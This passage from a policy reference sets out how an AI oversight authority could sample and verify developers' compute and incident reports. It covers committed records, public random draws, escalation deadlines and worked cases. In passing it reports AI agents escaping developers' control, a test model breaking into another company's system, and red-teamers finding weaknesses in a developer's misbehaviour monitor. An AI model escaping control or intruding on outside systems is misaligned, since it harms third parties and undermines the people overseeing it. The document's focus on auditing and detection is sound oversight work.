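Other laws and bills tie the penalty to the size of the company or the project. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that cost $500 million, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

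### What else a finding costs

A company that hides an incident risks more than the fine under SB 53, California's reporting law. The state's November 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53's cap on fines doesn't limit either claim. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also wants damages. The Attorney General opened a formal investigation in September and sued about two months later, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations.

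Investors may impose a larger cost. Asianet Newsable cites a report that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If news of a concealed incident lowered that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose at least $15 billion, or 15,000 times the maximum fine.

Costs on this scale could make rare checks effective. If concealment gained a developer $50 million and exposure cost it $1 billion, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to offset the gain. But a developer cannot know whether a prosecutor will sue or investors will care, and it may persuade itself that they won't.

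A company that honestly discloses an incident can face the same costs, so an authority that wants to encourage reporting has to make concealment cost more than the incident itself would have. A fine of at most $1 million adds little to that difference.

### The covert-adversary argument

Some compute verification researchers argue that a single detection may be enough to ruin a cheater. Cankaya borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Unlike an open attacker, which can fail repeatedly and try again, a covert adversary has to get past every check, because one failure reveals what it is doing.

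This means defence takes much less effort, because a random sample has to catch only one of the cheater's false records. Several weak checks can also add up to a strong one. If three independent methods each catch a violation 30% of the time, at least one of them would catch it 66% of the time.

One serious objection, which Cankaya recognises, is that a cheater can blame a failed check on a malfunction. If one honest check in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, an authority that runs 10,000 checks should expect about ten failures from an honest developer, so an eleventh, caused by cheating, would prove nothing. Twenty or more failures would be hard to blame on malfunctions, which would produce that many in only about one in 290 such sets of checks. A cheater can therefore hide only a few violations among the errors.

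If every mismatch were treated as cheating, false accusations would soon destroy any agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its innocent errors look like. Both sides would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more of the evidence, until they establish whether a mismatch came from a fault or a lie.

The argument also assumes that exposure is disastrous. It might be for the rival governments Cankaya had in mind, because the discovery of one secret training run could end a treaty. Exposure seems less dangerous for companies. In 2026, OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and it kept releasing new models. Another finding might do the company serious harm, but a regulator shouldn't count on it being ruinous.

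### Fixing the records before the draw

Random selection deters a company only if it can't correct the chosen records before the inspector sees them. As in the Merced election audit, the solution is to fix the records first and make the draw afterwards:

1. The company lists its records for the period and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anybody alters the record.
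2. It combines these into a single fingerprint and gives that to the authority. It can no longer change, add or remove a record without creating a mismatch.
3. Someone then produces a random number, called a seed, that the company could not have foreseen. For its election audits, Colorado gets one by rolling ten-sided dice in public.
4. A published formula turns the seed into a list of records to check.
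5. The company hands over those records. The inspector confirms that they match the fingerprints and then examines their contents.

A developer must finalize its records before it sees which ones will be checked. The hypothetical developer that declared 8×10^24 FLOP faced 29 checks on 7.2 million chip-hours. If it saw the draw first, it would need to tidy up only 29 records.

The company must not be able to influence the seed either. If the authority derived the seed from the company's combined fingerprint, the company could change a trivial detail in a record, see which chip-hours the new fingerprint selected, and repeat this until the draw missed all its false entries. With 29 checks and 7.7% of entries false, about one draw in ten would miss them all, so the company would need about ten attempts. An authority that chose the seed alone could cheat in a similar way, to target a company it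 disliked or spare one it favoured. Rolling dice in public prevents both kinds of cheating, as does using a public service such as the one run by the American standards agency NIST, which publishes a new random number every minute.

The authority should publish its method and sample size in advance, and the seed afterwards, so that anyone can repeat the draw. It has to keep the selection secret until the records are fixed and, for a physical inspection, until the inspectors arrive. For surprise visits, it can choose a secret number, publish its cryptographic hash, and combine the number with a public random number that appears later. The company then cannot work out the selection before the visit, and the authority can prove afterwards that it followed the draw by revealing the secret number.

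A leaked selection list defeats the purpose of sampling, because companies can revise the selected records before inspectors see them. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges. Some of its former staff had obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB was about to inspect and had revised the files for those audits. The settlement also covered cheating in training exams.

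Locking a record against later changes does not make it true, so the inspector still needs a way to check its contents. But a developer that lies must write the false records before it knows which ones it will have to defend. If the records are kept, the authority can also recheck them years later with methods that did not exist when the developer wrote them.

### How financial overseers mix their rules

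Financial overseers seldom rely on one selection rule. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. SEC staff had not reviewed Enron's annual reports for several years. Section 408 of the Act now requires the SEC to review every listed company's disclosures at least once every three years. In deciding when to review a company, it must consider whether the company:

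- has made a material correction to its published results;
- has a share price that moves much more than those of other companies;
- is among the largest by market value;
- is an emerging company with an unusual ratio of share price to earnings;
- has a significant effect on an important part of the economy.

The SEC can add other factors. The three-year minimum prevents companies from escaping review indefinitely by looking ordinary. Companies could predict reviews on a strict three-year cycle by counting from the last one, but the SEC may come back sooner, and it keeps its detailed criteria secret. However, staff mostly read what the company has filed and send it questions, so a consistent set of false figures could pass.

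The PCAOB inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. It chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk and some at random, and doesn't let the firm influence the choice. Because most are chosen for risk, the share of inspected audits with serious faults is a poor guide to the firm's other audits.

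The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits to improve its targeted ones. It scores each tax return by how likely an audit is to change the tax due, and keeps the formula secret. If it updated the formula using only the audits that the formula had selected, it would keep finding the kinds of evasion it already knew about. It therefore also audits a random sample, which included about 45,000 individual returns for 2001. An earlier random audit programme last covered returns for 1988. The IRS cancelled the next round in 1995 after protests about the burden on honest taxpayers, so for over a decade it had to rely on patterns from the 1980s.

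An AI authority would have too few developers to train a formula for scoring them. It could instead score the training jobs or test transcripts within each company and use random checks to learn what its scores miss.

### Evidence on random and targeted checks

Targeted inspections usually find and prevent more problems per visit if the inspector has useful information. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimates that pollution inspections chosen by the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) finds that a randomly assigned inspection of an American workplace prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and calculates that better targeting could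 have more than doubled the number of injuries prevented. That calculation was possible only because the workplace safety agency had chosen some sites at random.

A poor scoring formula can be worse than none. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes a year in Senegal when tax inspectors chose half of the audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion. The inspectors knew things about local businesses that were not in the data. An AI authority in its first years would have neither a tested formula nor inspectors with such experience, which is a reason to start by choosing a larger share of its checks at random.

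Random audits can also change behaviour. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, followed taxpayers in a British random audit programme that covered more than 53,000 returns. Audited people reported more tax for five years afterwards, which brought in more money than the audits themselves. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their reporting.

In a 1995 experiment, the state of Minnesota warned 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian found in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (2001) that people on low and middle incomes then reported more tax than a comparison group, but those on high incomes reported less. One explanation is that wealthy taxpayers with good advisers treated the audit as a negotiation and began with a low offer. Frontier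 developers, which have plenty of lawyers, may behave more like the high-income taxpayers.

### Checks prompted by outside signals

An authority can also wait for a whistleblower, a news story or a complaint. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them and the media 13%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. These shares cover only frauds that somebody discovered, but they suggest that an authority that ignored outside signals would miss many cases.

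The main example for AI comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which had examined the Hugging Face attack. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026). By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either developer.

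The cause of the inquiry is less clear. Infobae, citing Reuters, attributes it to a series of incidents that came to light from July onwards. But *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. The later incidents may have widened an existing investigation.

The inquiry shows how much an authority can demand once something has caught its attention. The FTC used its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a declared compute total near a threshold or a legal definition of an AI incident. It could compare what the companies told customers with their internal documents. That power is not directly connected to compute, so a false training total might never come up unless it had misled consumers.

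Selection based on signals also benefits companies that keep quiet or never search their records. Companies can discourage whistleblowers too. California accuses OpenAI of doing so, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. Rivals may complain in bad faith, and reporters tend to cover famous companies.

Rewards can encourage employees to disclose more information. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward. If California copied the SEC's rule without raising its own fines, a whistleblower who exposed a single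 violation would receive nothing, because SB 53 caps the fine for each violation at $1 million.

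## A combined selection rule for AI reports

A developer that knows how an authority picks its checks will look for a gap in the rule. Declaring a low total avoids a margin trigger, and a random check of single records misses small errors. Different rules have different gaps, so an authority can close more of them by combining rules. Recent proposals for AI verification already contain some parts of a combined rule.

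### What current proposals would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors first verify the declared uses of an operator's chips by confirming that its models and outputs came from the computation it describes, and that tests on them give the results it reports. They then verify that there are no undeclared uses by accounting for all the work in known data centres and searching for hidden ones. Sampling declared jobs helps only with the first task.

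*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends up to six largely independent layers of evidence. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These could start soonest, but they work less well if a violation needs only a few loyal accomplices. Operators could probably get round the technical layers until research advances.

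Cankaya's 2026 system overview relies on random challenges to records that the operator has already fixed with fingerprints. To make the challenges more precise, the operator supplies a manifest of which stretches of data belong to which files, and the facility that examines the data checks those labels. Cankaya expects checking only a total, such as a model's training FLOP, to be too coarse for a treaty between rivals. Such a check could not show, for example, whether an operator had used a permitted model for a banned purpose.

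In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a company as a whole. They warn against "abstraction errors", which are wrong conclusions that come from judging the whole company by one part. An auditor would make this error by testing a company's best-behaved public model and assuming that the models it uses internally are just as safe. Brundage and colleagues propose combining regular in-depth audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

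Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the highest level, auditors can rule out deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An authority that wants to catch a developer lying about its compute needs something close to level 4, at least for that figure.

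### How much outsiders get to choose

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Most of the evaluators' work concerns how models behave, but the terms show how much choice a developer will give an outsider.

METR has the widest access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need approval to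 publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes another condition, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may say so.

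Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on one set of internal evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

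METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why it matters who selects the evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested. But Anthropic also wrote the internal version, and the reviewers lacked the access to look for what it left out.

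METR had much more information for a separate assessment in November. Over about 11 weeks, it analysed internal data provided by Anthropic and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much the company's development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

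| Arrangement | What the outsiders could examine | What the company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data that Anthropic provided, and staff interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrowly defined details |
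| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |

In both reviews, the unpublished evidence looked worse for Anthropic than the published evidence. That is a good reason to let the outside reviewer choose which evidence to examine. METR's staff inside Anthropic come closest to this, because they can look for evidence themselves. An authority checking compute or incident reports would also need a complete list of records and the right to sample it at random.

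### The proposed rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal. It applies the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to every developer on a register of those that control more than 1,000 advanced chips, whether they own or rent them. With a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and a realistic 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the threshold. The rule has six parts:

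1. **A random floor.** Every registered developer gets at least 60 checks a year, however little compute it declares. The authority draws them from the chip-hours at all its sites together, after the developer has fixed its records. If 3.8% of the chip-hours have false records, 60 draws have a 90% chance of hitting at least one.
2. **More checks near the threshold.** The sample grows as the declared margin shrinks, following the formula for a risk-limiting audit of chip-hours with a 10% risk limit. The increase is smooth, so a developer cannot halve its checks by moving its total slightly.
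3. **A comparison of estimates.** The authority must review a report if two estimates of the same training run differ by more than a factor of two. At least one must come from records that the developer did not write, such as a cloud company's bills.
4. **A yearly average.** Inspectors record the size and direction of every discrepancy, including those that pass. The authority averages them for each model across all sites, to test the threshold, and then across all the developer's models, to look for a habit of understating.
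5. **A sample of logs.** Each developer files a yearly count of incidents, even if it is zero, with a list of its test environments and the searches it has made. Inspectors test whether the environments were properly isolated, read a random sample of the transcripts that the developer's software did not flag, and plant known examples to test that software.
6. **Escalation with deadlines.** A failed check leads to fixed steps, so that neither side can let a dispute drift.

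Inspectors need their own access to logs because a company's search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan missed one of its four incidents, and that the scan relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because the company wanted to disclose quickly.

For compute, escalation would work like this:

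| Step | What leads to it | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A check fails, or two estimates differ by more than a factor of two | The developer hands over the underlying records | 10 days |
| Second look | A failed check remains unexplained | The inspector measures again with a different method | 30 days |
| Larger sample | The failure stands | The inspector keeps drawing until the evidence meets the risk limit, up to 500 checks | 60 days |
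| Full account | The larger sample leaves doubt, the yearly average is over its limit, or a gap between estimates remains unexplained | The developer accounts for all its chip-hours | 90 days |

A missing or altered record leads straight to the full account because it counts as a failure in itself under Cankaya's system. If the developer misses the last deadline, the authority treats the model as above the threshold until the developer accounts for its chips. The developer must then notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, but it pays no fine unless the authority proves a violation.

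### One year with three developers

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each rent chips for 30 days to train one model, and use no other chips that year. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second.

| Developer | Chips | Declared total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10,000 | 9.5×10^24 FLOP | 9.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Birch | 20,000 | 5×10^24 FLOP | 2×10^25 FLOP |
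| Cedar | 10,000, at five sites | 8.5×10^24 FLOP | 1.06×10^25 FLOP |

Alder is honest, Birch has left out three quarters of its compute, and Cedar's chips did 25% more work than declared in every hour. Under the simple band from 9×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, the authority would have reviewed only Alder.

The inspectors' measurements have a random error of 30% and a shared error of 4%, both given as standard deviations. A single check fails only if the chip did at least 90% more work than declared, or if the record is missing or altered. Even so, 1% of honest checks fail, mostly because of faulty equipment.

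**Birch** is the easiest to catch. Its cloud company's bill shows 20,000 chips for 30 days, which at 40% utilisation would have performed about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, four times the declared total. Birch has ten days to explain the gap, and claims that most of the chips were idle. Meanwhile, the authority draws its sample of 60 chip-hours. About 17 of the 60 should be false if Birch hid the work in as few chip-hours as possible, and all 60 will be if it spread the work evenly. Birch cannot give a full account within 90 days, so the authority treats its model as above the threshold.

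**Cedar** looks normal for most of the year. Its bills suggest about 10^25 FLOP, well within a factor of two of its declaration. Its 25% excess is also far below the limit for a single check, so it adds less than one failure to the 60 on average and gives inspectors at any one site little reason for concern. At the end of the year, the authority averages the results from all five sites. It has set the limit for this average at 8.5%, so that a developer whose true total reached the threshold would have a 5% chance of passing. Cedar's average should be about 25%, and its chance of passing is less than one in 600. An honest developer with the same declaration would exceed the limit about 6% of the time.

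**Alder** has done nothing wrong but faces the most checks. Without a second review of failed checks, honest failures would be hard to distinguish from a small number of false records, and Alder would need about 830 checks on average to meet the risk limit. If a second review clears four out of five honest failures and never clears a false record, the average falls to about 180.

The yearly average is a bigger problem for Alder, because its margin is only 5.3% of its declared total and the inspectors' shared error is 4%. To keep the same 5% chance of missing a developer over the threshold, the authority would have to set the limit below zero, and Alder would exceed it about 69% of the time. Even with unlimited checks, an honest Alder would have a 90% chance of passing only if the shared error were below about 1.8%. Alder might therefore find it cheaper to accept the duties of a developer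 above the threshold, or to train its next model with a wider margin.

In the sample of logs, inspectors find an incident that Alder did not know about. Alder had reported no incidents, but it had not searched any of its 200,000 test runs. Inspectors test its 200 environments and discover that five were open to the internet. In one of them, a model had broken into another company's system. Birch also had an incident, but it appears in only one transcript, from an environment that inspectors had no reason to suspect. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts from 200,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including it, and inspectors do not find it.

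| Part of the rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | Honest, but may have a false alarm | Caught | Mostly passes | Small errors everywhere; chips that are not on the list |
| More checks near the threshold | About 180 checks instead of 60 | No extra checks | No extra checks | Anything the floor misses when the declared margin is wide |
| Comparison of estimates | Passes | Caught | Passes | Gaps of less than a factor of two; estimates built on the same false data |
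| Yearly average | Probably flagged, though honest | Caught | Caught | Errors that the inspectors' instruments share; chips that are not on the list |
| Sample of logs | Finds an incident | Misses an incident | Nothing to find | Rare incidents of a kind nobody expected |
| Escalation | May have to give a full account | Forces a decision | Forces a decision | Harm that occurs before the deadlines pass |

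The year would have gone differently if Birch had listed 5,000 chips with one cloud company and secretly used 15,000 more from a second. The listed chips would really have performed 5×10^24 FLOP, at a normal 39% utilisation. Every record the authority could draw would be true, the bills would match, and the yearly average would be close to zero. Strong benchmark scores might raise suspicion, but the best chance of catching Birch would be a report from an employee, or from the second cloud company about its large customers. The register of chips therefore needs entries from the companies that sell and rent them.

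A developer could also split its missing compute, hiding some in a few false records and the rest in small understatements everywhere. Both the single checks and the yearly average would then be less likely to catch it. No part of the rule would help with a report that is accurate but covers the wrong things.

### Cost

The three developers would need about 300 checks in all, which at one working day per check is less than a year's work for two inspectors. But large developers use their chips all year. By the earlier calculation, one with 100,000 chips and a margin of 2×10^24 FLOP would need about 3,630 checks. That would occupy more than 16 inspectors for a year, nearly half the staff the AI Office's evaluation unit had when its powers took effect.

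Large fleets of chips would therefore need automated checks. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

The industry can afford a lot of checking. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR has reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. Deciding who should pay is harder. Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could pay the authority a fee for each registered chip, and the authority could hire and assign the inspectors.

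### Trade secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. After METR's November assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on similar grounds, arguing that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster.

This is a better argument against publishing the records than against letting an inspector see them. The authority could examine the sampled records at the developer's site and publish only the number of checks, the number of failures and the result. The inspector would learn roughly how heavily the chips were used, but the developer already has to report its training compute to the authority on request. Checks of logs are more intrusive, because transcripts may reveal new training methods or customers' data.

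A developer should be able to redact what the authority publishes, but not the list it samples from. Published results should state whether a redaction affected the conclusion, as METR's do. Outsiders would still have to trust the authority's judgement, so a second inspector with the same access should occasionally repeat its work.

### Inspectors as a security risk

An inspector who holds records from every major developer is an attractive target. METR (2026) describes two security incidents it had that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried without success to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

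The safest approach is for inspectors to hold as little information as possible, such as only the fingerprints in Cankaya's system. Even then, a dishonest verifier could leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a fault. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. When someone has to read sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

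The authority also gains power it could abuse, for example by harassing a company with repeated checks or passing what it learns to a favoured rival. A public draw limits the authority's choice of targets, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the monitoring equipment.

### False alarms

If 30 honest developers all had Cedar's margin and measurement errors, the yearly average would wrongly flag about two of them each year. Each flagged developer would have the heavy burden of accounting for every chip-hour within 90 days.

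The authority could reduce the number of false alarms by repeating the measurements with a different instrument. It should also treat the first steps as routine requests and keep them confidential. A wide tolerance at the start would flag fewer honest developers, but it would also miss cases like Cedar. The fairest way to reduce false alarms is to improve the instruments, and the authority should pay for calibrating them.

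### Rules that go out of date

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold covers different capabilities, and a tolerance based on this year's chips may be wrong for next year's.

The law could therefore set out the six parts and let the authority set the numbers. Each year, the authority would measure how often honest checks fail, reset the sample sizes and tolerances, and publish them before the next draw. It could also make an extra draw after a major release. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to every audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that Cedar's model was below the threshold should lapse if Cedar trains the model further.

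Cankaya's doubts about compute totals are harder to answer. If lawmakers stop caring about training FLOP, there is little point in an authority measuring it precisely. But fixed records of chip-hours could still be useful after a FLOP threshold is dropped, because inspectors could use them to investigate other questions, such as which model a chip was running and whether the chip was being used for training or to serve customers.

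Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader objection to verification and auditing plans. She points out that AI companies do not usually make standardized safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The rule avoids much of this problem by checking narrower claims. An inspector can find out whether a chip was busy or whether a model entered another company's system without determining how dangerous the model is. Passing those checks would not mean that a developer is safe, and an authority should avoid implying that it does.

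### What could start now

Some parts could begin under existing powers, while others need legislation or equipment:

| Part of the rule | Possible now | Needs new law | Needs new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of estimates | The AI Office can request developers' documentation | Clear access to cloud companies' bills | No |
| Random floor and extra checks | Developers could volunteer their job logs | A full chip inventory and a right to draw from it | Yes, to check reliably what a chip did |
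| Yearly average | One authority can combine its own results | Sharing results across borders, in many cases | More accurate instruments |
| Sample of logs | Embedded evaluators could do it by agreement | Yearly incident counts and access to transcripts | No |
| Escalation | The AI Office can ask for explanations | The full account and its consequences | No |

Voluntary checks would be the quickest way to start. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask for a complete list of test runs, draw some at random and publish how many they read. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the software OpenAI uses to flag bad behaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. Outsiders could extend that work by planting known incidents among a developer's transcripts.

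In Europe, the AI Office could first ask developers for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, with the numbers behind them. It could also ask for a random selection of job logs as further information, though a developer might dispute its power to do so. California would need legislation for almost every part of the rule. Its November 2026 recommendations would provide some of the access, but lawmakers would have to add random selection.

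The equipment will take longest. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists in-person inspection as a low-tech way to track chips, and inspectors could start counting them without new devices. Finding out what a chip did is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes one scheme that would need special-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for analysing confidential records. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes sending all of a cluster's traffic through a device that records fingerprints. The verifier would then pick outputs at random, and the operator would have to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs could have produced them. The better the permitted work predicts the outputs, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.
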